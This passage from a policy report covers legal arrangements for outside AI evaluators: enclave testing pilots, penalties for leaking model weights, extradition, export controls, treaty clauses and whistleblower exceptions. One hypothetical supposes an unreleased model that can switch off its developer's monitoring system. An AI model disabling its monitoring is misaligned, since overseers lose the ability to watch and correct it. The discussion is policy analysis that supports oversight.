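The trial didn't show that enclaves can protect the largest models. These run on many processors, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could reveal proprietary information. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The trial tested how two organisations reach agreement, but not how well the enclave resists an attacker. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*,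 Beers and Toner (2025) argue that the basic research problems are solved but the largest models will require significant engineering work.

A pilot in August 2026 went further by using real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that evaluators tested one of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite models without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see their questions. The evaluators were AVERI, the auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). AVERI alone decrypted and graded its results (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is small and inexpensive and was already on sale, although Google and OpenMined call it "frontier class". The pilot is good evidence that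 a company will put a commercial model into an enclave for outsiders to test, but weak evidence that it would do the same with a much larger unreleased one.

Both trials only involved sending questions to a model. White-box work, which studies a model's internals, is harder. But Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, reports that the think tank Pour Demain has run an open-source tool for this work inside enclaves, with an overhead of 33% to 38%. If independent tests confirm this, many evaluators could study activations without holding the weights. The developer would still have to limit which measurements leave the enclave.

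An enclave also can't make a developer take part. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's projects before they wrote, the model's owner could reject any question, and they suggest legislation to require access for important research. A legal status might then be used mainly to decide who may submit tests to an enclave, with criminal penalties for the few people who could get around its controls.

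### A ladder of sanctions

A law could match each sanction to what the person knew and did. The prison terms below are suggestions.

| Conduct | Sanction on the person | Sanction on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a security rule by mistake and reports it promptly | Extra training | Must correct the cause |
| Breaks rules repeatedly or hides a mistake | Suspension, then loss of status | Inspection, and a fine if managers tolerated it |
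| Knowingly copies weights without permission | Permanent loss of status and up to two years in prison | Suspension until it passes an inspection |
| Knowingly discloses weights, whatever the motive | Permanent loss of status and up to five years in prison | Loss of licence if its controls were inadequate |
| Sells weights or passes them to a foreign state | Confiscation of any payment, and prosecution under existing laws with longer sentences | Criminal fines if it took part |

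A licensing authority would use the lighter penalties most often. It can suspend someone on the day it finds a breach, whereas more than two years passed between Google's first discovery of Ding's uploads and his conviction. The authority should decide on suspensions itself, since a developer could otherwise get a critic suspended by alleging a breach just before a damaging report. It could suspend someone immediately for up to 14 days, but would then have to confirm the suspension with written reasons or restore access.

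Fines on organisations should depend on their income. A fine of $1 million might close a small nonprofit but would hardly affect a global accounting firm. Regular inspections would matter more than the size of the fine, because they raise the chance of finding bad security before anything leaks.

The third step makes unauthorised copying a crime in itself, with a modest sentence. If the facility raises an alarm whenever someone tries to export a large file, the risk of getting caught would be high. Nagin's evidence suggests that a modest sentence with a high risk of getting caught deters better than a long sentence that few offenders expect to serve.

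### Honest researchers and spies

One objection to harsh penalties is that they would scare off honest researchers without deterring spies. Honest researchers gain nothing from a leak, so the risk of prison only makes the work less attractive to them, and they can usually find another job. A foreign agent under orders to get this job can't turn it down as easily.

Severe penalties could therefore make the pool of evaluators worse. If one agent applies alongside 199 honest researchers and the penalties deter 100 of the researchers, the agent's share of the pool doubles from 0.5% to 1%. The expected loss from the agent stays the same, but the public gets about half as much useful research.

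This is a strong argument against long prison sentences for vague offences, but a weaker one against the ladder, under which nobody goes to prison for an honest mistake and prompt reporting protects a person's status. Academics who study confidential census records already accept a maximum sentence of five years for disclosing them, which suggests that a narrow criminal penalty need not drive researchers away.

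Some would still worry about a mistaken or politically motivated prosecution, since even a defendant who is acquitted can spend years and a great deal of money on the case. A law could require a senior prosecutor to approve each case and make the state pay the legal costs of anyone acquitted. Beers and Toner also want a safe harbour that would legally protect people who audit AI systems from account suspensions and reprisals. It could cover good-faith testing, including attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, but not removing the weights from the facility. The first recommendation on the summary page for the report by Hurel and colleagues is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, and a penalty that drove evaluators out of the field would impede it.

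The other half of the objection is largely correct. The ladder of penalties would do little to deter a trained agent with a safe country to flee to, even if its upper steps were harsher. A legislature that worries mainly about spies should focus on export limits, rules requiring two people to approve access to the weights, and enclaves, all of which work even against someone who isn't afraid of prison.

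## Binding evaluators from other countries

A secrecy offence is much harder to enforce against an evaluator who lives abroad. A French researcher could swear an oath in Washington, work honestly for months, then fly home and publish the model's weights. To punish the researcher, the US would need a law that applies to conduct in France and help from the French government.

### Where a secrecy offence applies

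A state can punish crimes committed on its territory by anyone (territorial jurisdiction) and can extend its laws to what its citizens do abroad (nationality jurisdiction). A foreign evaluator who leaks from their own country may fall outside both. US courts also presume that an Act of Congress applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and an oath doesn't change that. If the statute behind the oath did not mention conduct abroad, a court might well find that a researcher who leaked from Lyon had committed no US crime.

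The Economic Espionage Act does mention it. Under 18 U.S.C. 1837, the Act applies to conduct abroad in two situations:

- The offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation formed under US law.
- Someone committed an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States.

A foreign evaluator would therefore be liable only if some part of the scheme, even a small one, took place in the US. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a civil case, a federal appeals court held that using US trade shows to market products built on stolen secrets was enough. Copying weights from a server in California would probably count too. But if the evaluator had studied the weights on a computer in Paris and sold a copy to a company in Asia, there might be no act in the US on which to base liability.

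Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 covers disclosures abroad by British citizens and by Crown servants, who include civil servants of any nationality. But it appears not to cover a non-British civil servant who resigns and then leaks from abroad. A law on evaluators could close this gap by binding everyone who has accepted a duty of secrecy, wherever they live and whatever job they hold when they leak. International law lets states punish foreigners abroad for some acts that threaten national security. Leaking a dangerous model might qualify, but a leak that only cost a company sales probably would not.

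### Getting the evaluator back

A federal court cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant present, so the US would usually have to request extradition. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries, often with a possible sentence of at least a year. The two offences need not have the same name. Dual criminality is a serious problem for a new offence of copying weights without permission. The offence would be useful because existing laws don't cover the conduct, so many other countries would have no equivalent.

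Extradition treaties commonly exclude political offences, and espionage is the standard example. A legislature that wants other countries to extradite evaluators should therefore define the offence as a breach of professional trust or a theft of confidential information. Treating model weights as state secrets might lead to longer sentences but fewer extraditions.

Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. France will not hand over anyone who was French at the time of the offence, except to other EU countries. Germany's constitution has a similar rule, and China and Russia do not extradite their nationals either. The US and the UK do extradite theirs. A country that refuses can often try its citizen at home, but its prosecutors must then find an offence in their own law, get evidence from a foreign developer and spend public money prosecuting a case over that company's loss.

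A leaker who is safe from extradition at home can still be arrested while traveling. Yanjun Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer whom a US court sentenced to 20 years, was out of reach in China, which has no extradition treaty with the US. But he traveled to Belgium in 2018, where police arrested him, and Belgium extradited him. Having to avoid dozens of countries for life is still a burden for a leaker, though someone who intends to stay at home might not care.

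Contracts are easier to enforce across borders than criminal penalties. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards made in other member countries. A developer could therefore collect damages from a foreign evaluator without extradition, if the evaluator could pay.

### When showing something counts as exporting it

Export control lets a government act before anyone leaks. US regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Reading a document or hearing an explanation can count as a release, so a French evaluator in San Francisco might need a licence to look at controlled technology that never leaves the building. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees.

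US export controls continue to apply after technology leaves the country. A British institute that received controlled technology from a US company could need American permission to send it to Japan, or to show it to an employee from a third country. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the offender wanted anyone to profit. As written, the law would therefore cover an evaluator who publishes model weights on principle, whom US trade secret law may miss, but only if the weights were controlled.

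### The control on weights, from 2025 to 2026

For a time, the United States controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, created the control in January 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that it covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Exporting those weights to any country would require a licence. The control exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published ones. It also covered weights produced abroad with certain US-controlled chips. BIS did not think any existing model met the threshold.

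The control, listed as ECCN 4E091, was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of that rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office decided that the non-enforcement policy was also a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the old rule, because the government generally has five years to bring a case.

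On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including an Anthropic employee in the US, could access its Mythos and Fable models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the restriction as applying to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

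The letter went well beyond the 2025 control by treating ordinary use of a model over the internet as an export. But BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), written by lawyers at Mayer Brown, also notes that a bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the agency may not have had that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

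On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models. In return, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. All of this was done by letter, and nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out.

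BIS finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Its replacement concerns advanced chips and the data centres that use them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes ECCN 4E091 and the related rule on weights produced abroad. As a result, no US export rule specifically controlled model weights in early December 2026. The new rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still change it (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Commerce could also send another letter, and older rules could cover a model that revealed, for example, controlled weapons technology.

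For an accredited evaluator, the June letter is the more worrying precedent. It restricted access by nationality, so a vetted Canadian at a US nonprofit would have lost access while an unvetted American kept it, at least until Anthropic shut everything down. If Congress restored a control on weights, it could exempt accredited evaluators who are nationals of named countries, on the condition that they are bound by a duty of secrecy.

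### A request to keep models from Britain

The US government can also keep foreign evaluators out without using export law. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until the US had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an official who called this the policy for every new frontier model. Yet UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

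A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes it as an order, but no published order has emerged. The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph).

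British law could not have prevented this. Even if Parliament made every UK AISI employee swear an oath, an American company could still turn them away to please its own government. But a reliable penalty for leaks would answer one argument for keeping them out, since US officials said they wanted to make sure systems were secure before sharing models with partners.

### How governments have tested models together

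The US and UK institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions a memorandum of understanding with the US institute, now CAISI, and the start of joint testing. The institutes published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December. Each institute ran its own tests on the models before their release, mainly on biology, cyberattacks and software development. The reports describe questions and tasks given to the models and do not suggest that either institute examined the weights.

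The US institute got its access through separate agreements with the developers. Neither those agreements nor the memorandum seems to have been published in a form that sets out who owed secrecy to whom. The testers' legal positions probably differed. An American employee who leaked a trade secret would have committed a crime under section 1905, but a British colleague who leaked the same file might only have broken their terms of employment.

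The wider network of institutes has tested less sensitive models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

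| Exercise | Who took part | Access to the model | Published secrecy agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | US and UK institutes | Unreleased models, tested with questions and tasks | None found |
| First network exercise, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download | None found |
| Second network exercise, early 2025 | Several members, testing in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both with downloadable weights | None found |
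| Third network exercise, 2025 | Several members, testing AI agents | Open and closed models, with tasks from public benchmarks | None found |

The network's exercises involved little secret information. They were meant to find out why institutes got different results from similar tests, for instance because of translation or the settings they chose. The network has since completed its first guide to best practice, which it discussed in Seoul in July 2026 (AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). Neither the exercises nor the guide tested whether ten governments could share an unreleased model without a leak.

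### Agreements on classified information

Governments that share military secrets usually sign a general security agreement first. Britain and the US have had one since 1961. Such an agreement matches each country's classification levels to the other's, so that SECRET material gets similar protection in both. The receiving country may show it only to people with a suitable clearance who need it for their work, and may not pass it to a third country without permission. If something leaks, the recipient investigates and informs the country that supplied it.

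Under such an agreement, the UK could rely on US vetting of AI evaluators, and both governments would know who had to investigate a leak. But these agreements protect classified information, and privately made model weights usually aren't classified. The agreements also leave punishment to each country's existing law.

A 1960 agreement between a group of NATO countries, including the US, the UK and France, comes closer. If one government orders an inventor to keep a defence invention secret, the others must also keep it secret when the inventor applies for a patent in their countries. This applies even if the invention belongs to a private company. Governments could write a similar agreement for model weights that each country had formally designated as protected, without classifying the whole model or vetting all of its developer's staff.

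Legal protection can also depend on who sends the weights. Britain's Official Secrets Act protects confidential information that the government obtained from another state, if its disclosure is damaging. This provision might cover a model's weights if CAISI sent them to UK AISI in confidence, but it would not cover them if the developer sent them directly.

### Limited access for non-citizens

The US can also let individual foreigners see some classified information. Non-citizens cannot get an ordinary security clearance, but a government agency can approve a limited access authorisation. The person must have a rare skill that a specific government contract needs and no available US citizen can supply. Investigators must be able to check the last ten years of the person's life. The authorisation goes no higher than SECRET, covers only the named work, and cannot include anything the US would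 refuse to release to the person's own country.

This last condition is sensible to copy for AI. A government that already shares a type of secret with Japan risks less by showing such a secret to a Japanese engineer, and the Japanese government has its own reasons to punish a leak. The requirement for a rare skill would work less well because it would make foreigners a last resort, even though an evaluator from outside the US may be more independent of American developers.

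The authorisation does not solve the problem of extradition. Its holder signs the same secrecy agreement as a cleared American, but can go home to a country that won't extradite its citizens and may regard the offence as political.

### Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Treaty inspectors already examine private companies' secrets in foreign countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to chemical plants to check that they aren't making weapons. Inspectors may see valuable production methods, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. Inspectors should ask only for the information they need, and each signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. A state can reject an inspector in advance, but not once an inspection is under way.

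Inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats while they are in the inspected country. The police can't arrest them and the courts can't try them, so a government can't jail an inspector who finds something embarrassing. After they leave, they keep immunity for their official acts.

If an inspector leaks a secret, the OPCW's director-general must investigate and can impose disciplinary penalties. In serious cases, the director-general may also waive the inspector's immunity, and the waiver must be explicit. Even then, a prosecutor needs a national offence that covers the leak and a way to bring the inspector to court. The Convention requires member states to punish their own nationals for chemical weapons activities anywhere in the world, but it has no matching rule for inspectors who leak secrets.

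The owner of the secret has little recourse against the organisation either, because the annex states that the OPCW is not liable for its staff's breaches of confidentiality. When Congress implemented the Convention in 1998, it therefore let companies sue the United States for wrongs that inspectors committed during an inspection. A government that required developers to admit foreign evaluators could offer similar protection, which would give it good reason to vet the evaluators carefully.

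The OPCW has used its rules on breaches to investigate leaks about its work on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. In February 2020 it published its conclusion that two former inspectors who disputed the official findings had breached confidentiality. No criminal case seems to have followed. The leaked material challenged the OPCW's conclusions, so the organisation was investigating its critics. An AI inspectorate should give such cases to someone outside its management.

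Full diplomatic immunity would be excessive for evaluators visiting a company in a friendly country. A treaty could protect them from prosecution for their findings, but not for copying or disclosing weights without permission. Prosecuting either act would then not require the evaluator's employer to waive immunity.

### A leak that starts in London

Suppose a US developer lets UK AISI study the weights of an unreleased model on the institute's servers in London. A French researcher employed there has permission to examine the files but not copy them. She copies them to a drive, resigns, moves to a third country and posts the weights online for free, because she believes nobody should own such a model. No foreign government is involved.

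| Country | Most likely charge | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Unauthorised access to data, for the copying; up to two years | She had permission to open the files; the UK must get her back |
| US | Theft of trade secrets; up to ten years | She wanted nobody to profit; the crime may have no link to US territory |
| France | Abuse of trust, up to five years, or breach of professional secrecy, up to one | The conduct must also be a crime where it happened |
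| Third country | Whatever its own law provides | It may have no suitable offence, or no interest in the case |

Britain has the simplest claim to jurisdiction, because she copied the weights in London. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access to data includes copying it, and permission must cover the specific kind of access. A prosecutor could argue that permission to examine the weights did not extend to copying them. The defence would reply that she only misused files she was allowed to open. The charge would cover only the copying, not the publication, which did far more harm. The Official Secrets Act would probably not cover the publication either, since she is not British and was no longer a civil servant when she published.

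The US has the strongest interest in the case but a weak legal position. She is not an American, so the Economic Espionage Act would apply only if she did something in the US to further the crime. Uploading the weights to an American server might be enough. The prosecutor would still have to prove that she intended someone to benefit economically. Under the 2025 export control, she would probably have needed a licence to send the weights from Britain to the third country, but that control no longer exists.

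French law can apply to her conduct abroad because she is French. For an offence of this seriousness, the conduct must also be punishable where it took place, and prosecution can begin only after a victim's complaint or an official report from that country. The British computer offence could satisfy the first condition for the copying. If she moved back to France, the French authorities would not hand her over to Britain or the US, so a French trial would be the only realistic option.

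If she had sold the weights, US prosecutors would have their economic motive but still not the link to US territory.

### What a treaty clause would change

The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material offers a tested model. Its members must make it a crime to steal nuclear material. They must be able to try their own nationals and anyone who commits the crime on their territory, and if they find a suspect they must either extradite that person or submit the case to their own prosecutors. A treaty on evaluators could require each member to:

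- make it a crime for an accredited evaluator to knowingly copy or disclose protected weights without permission, whatever the motive
- apply that law to its own nationals and to everyone it has accredited, wherever they commit the offence
- extradite suspects or put them on trial, and not treat the offence as political

Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty already requires EU states to prosecute such leaks of nuclear secrets on request, but the proposed clause would also have to bind countries outside the EU.

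If Britain, France and the third country had all joined the treaty, and UK AISI had formally accredited the researcher, Britain could charge her with the publication itself. The third country would have an equivalent offence, so dual criminality would no longer be an obstacle, and it would have to extradite her or try her. France could still refuse to extradite her if she went home, but it would have to submit the case to its own prosecutors. The treaty should give the accrediting country the first chance to prosecute, so that three governments don't bring competing cases.

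The clause would not help if she chose a country that had not signed. But an evaluator who might have to stay there for life has more to lose than one who can settle almost anywhere.

Such a treaty could be difficult to negotiate with the current US administration, since President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". But a narrow agreement to punish leaks might face less resistance, because it would protect mainly American companies and set no safety standards for them. It could start with the US, the UK and a few countries whose researchers already work on frontier models.

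Until such a treaty exists, an accrediting body could ask where each foreign applicant might later face trial. It could allow applicants from countries with a suitable offence to handle weights directly. The others could work through an enclave or in a supervised facility, where they would have no copy of the weights to take home. This would be fairer than banning foreigners, although a German or French researcher might reasonably object to stricter conditions because of a gap in their country's law that they cannot fix.

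## What a sworn evaluator may still disclose

A duty of secrecy that reassures developers could also silence an evaluator who finds a danger. Suppose an evaluator discovers that an unreleased model can switch off the system its developer uses to monitor it. The evidence may consist largely of trade secrets. If the law made it a crime to disclose anything learned during an evaluation, the evaluator could tell only the developer, which might prefer to launch on time. The law therefore has to state which disclosures stay legal, and the risks depend on who receives the information:

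- An authority, such as a regulator or prosecutor, may be able to make the developer act. It needs the full evidence, but it can keep that evidence secret.
- The public needs to know the result and how far to trust it. It rarely needs the technical details, and nobody can take them back after publication.
- Other evaluators can check the finding and look for the same flaw in other companies' models. However, they may also work for the developer's competitors.

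### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They were employees rather than evaluators, but the dispute was about what insiders may tell outsiders who work on safety.

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says that security staff asked three OpenAI researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research.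 METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation, in which Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact. A week later OpenAI fired all three researchers.

OpenAI said it fired the three researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said in a statement that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for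 the firings.

Balesni and Korbak attribute their firing by OpenAI to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. Korbak says it cited the way he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang was told she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and had reported the one sensitive email she opened by mistake.

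Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three say that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. They add that OpenAI was still working out its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was dealing with METR.

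Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep such evidence private, though he notes that most outside commentators believed the researchers. Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and the letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups. Evaluators learn much of what they know from a developer's staff, so a right to report would be less useful if those staff feared being fired for talking to evaluators.

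Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted answers by 13 November, but no reply seems to have become public by early December. Under OpenAI's November agreements, Transluce and Apollo can speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

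### Existing protections and their gaps

Several laws already protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, but legislators wrote most of them with employees in mind.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade secret law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | US federal, state or local officials, or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
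| California's SB 53 | A developer's employees who work on critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied by the AI Act | Workers, the self-employed, and contractors' staff | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | The organisation or an authority; the public under stricter conditions |

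Section 1833(b) clearly covers outside evaluators. It gives anyone who confidentially reports a suspected breach of the law to a US official immunity under federal and state trade secret law. But a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law, since no federal statute sets a general safety standard for frontier models. An evaluator might find a related breach, for instance of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The evaluator would then have to work out whether the developer may have broken the law before they could safely report the technical problem.

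The immunity also does not mention foreign officials, so a report to the EU's AI Office or UK AISI falls outside it. It applies only to trade secret law, so a developer could still sue for breach of an NDA, although a court might refuse to enforce a contract that forbids reporting a crime. If Congress created a separate offence for sworn evaluators, it would need to extend the immunity to cover it.

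SB 53 goes further because it covers dangers as well as breaches. Earlier versions of the bill included contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final text protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks. A METR researcher working at Anthropic is not Anthropic's employee, so the Act does not protect them. The researcher could report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services as a member of the public, but the Act would not stop Anthropic from ending their access in response.

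The Act also would not have protected the OpenAI researchers' messages to Greenblatt, because outside evaluators are not on its list of recipients. It might protect concerns they raised with managers. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Congress has considered wider protection. The Great American AI Act, a U.S. House discussion draft of June 2026, included a section headed "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". The FRONTIER Act's provisions on incident reporting and IVOs contain nothing similar. They would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of weights or a loss of control over a model. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers but could ignore those from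 the public.

EU law gives outsiders the most protection. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, which should include most evaluators. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. If they also reasonably believe that disclosing it is necessary to reveal the breach, they are not liable for the disclosure, even if it contains trade secrets. Contracts cannot remove these rights.

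An evaluator in the EU can also go public if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They don't have to wait if the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The directive still requires a breach, but this is less of an obstacle in the EU because developers of models with systemic risk have a legal duty to assess and reduce those risks. However, the Act may not yet apply to unreleased models. The directive also takes effect through national laws, which would offer little help if a developer sues the evaluator in California.

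### Secrecy without a public-interest defence

The UK's Official Secrets Act 1989 takes a much stricter approach. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, gave secret documents to a newspaper in 1997 and claimed he was exposing wrongdoing. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that he could not argue in his defence that the disclosures were in the public interest. A jury convicted him later that year, and he received a six-month prison sentence.

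The judges decided that this did not violate his right to free expression, because the Act did not ban disclosure completely. Shayler could have taken his concerns to a staff counsellor, the police, the attorney general or ministers. He could also have asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. Their reasoning suggests that a strict duty of secrecy is easier to justify when the people bound by it have other ways to raise concerns. These routes may not satisfy someone who thinks the government itself is at fault. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended an independent commissioner to receive such complaints and a public-interest defence, but Parliament has adopted neither.

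A new secrecy offence could also weaken protection that evaluators already have. British employment law protects many workers who report a danger to health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. But it does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. If Parliament made it an offence, without exceptions, for sworn evaluators to disclose a developer's secrets, an evaluator who warned a regulator could be prosecuted and also lose their job.

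### Disclosure as part of the licence

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill on IVOs, would require an IVO that determines a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order. A duty to report protects an evaluator better than a right to report, because the developer cannot fairly call a required referral disloyal and the evaluator cannot agree to stay silent in exchange for further work.

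For less urgent problems, the bill relies on the IVO's regular reports. The government receives each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't soften it before officials see it. The lead assessor must certify that each report omits nothing material. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report to both the government and the developer.

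The public sees less, because a developer can redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention methods, public safety, national security or personal privacy. It may redact only as far as reasonably necessary, and must describe and justify what it removed. The Under Secretary can review a redaction on their own initiative or at the request of the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general, and can read the original text in private. The IVO cannot formally request this review, even though it knows best whether a redaction hides an important finding. Journalists cannot get the original through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts it.

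Because these rules work through organisations, an engineer who sees an imminent danger cannot make a referral if the IVO's managers disagree. The managers might disagree partly because they want to keep the client. The auditors who check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks have no comparable duty to alert the government. The bill also has no procedure for warning another IVO that its client's models may have the same flaw.

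### Exceptions for a sworn status

A law that created sworn status could fill these gaps with a short list of exceptions. In plain words, it might tell evaluators:

1. You may tell the licensing authority, a prosecutor or another official named in this law anything that you reasonably believe reveals a serious danger or a breach of the law. You do not need permission from your employer or the developer.
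2. You may tell your lawyer what they need to know to advise you, and you may give protected information to a court under seal.
3. If there is an immediate threat to life, you may warn anyone who can prevent the harm, but only with the details they need.
4. You may always publish your overall conclusions, the limits on your access, and the fact that the developer removed material.
5. If you report a serious danger and the authority gives you no reasoned answer within 30 days, you may publish what people need to understand the danger.
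6. You may discuss a flaw with another sworn evaluator whom the authority has approved for that subject. You may not pass on the developer's training methods.
7. A developer's employees may speak to you in confidence about safety. The developer may not punish them for it, and may not punish you for using any of these exceptions.
8. None of this allows you to copy or hand over model weights, or to publish instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack. No contract can take these exceptions away.

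A reasonable belief would be enough, so an evaluator who raised an honest false alarm would not go to prison. The wait is 30 days rather than the EU's three months because a developer could train and release a model in three months. An evaluator might still be unsure whether they may publish a particular sentence. The authority should offer advance rulings, with an appeal to an independent tribunal, and nobody should face prosecution for relying on a ruling.

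Evaluators would need practical help to share findings with one another. In a statement quoted in a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva (2026) republished, Anthropic said that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report what they find. The authority could create a standard form for describing a flaw and how to test for it, without naming the developer or explaining how it built the model. Evaluators at other companies could then run the test without learning a competitor's secrets.

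### Could the exceptions become leaks?

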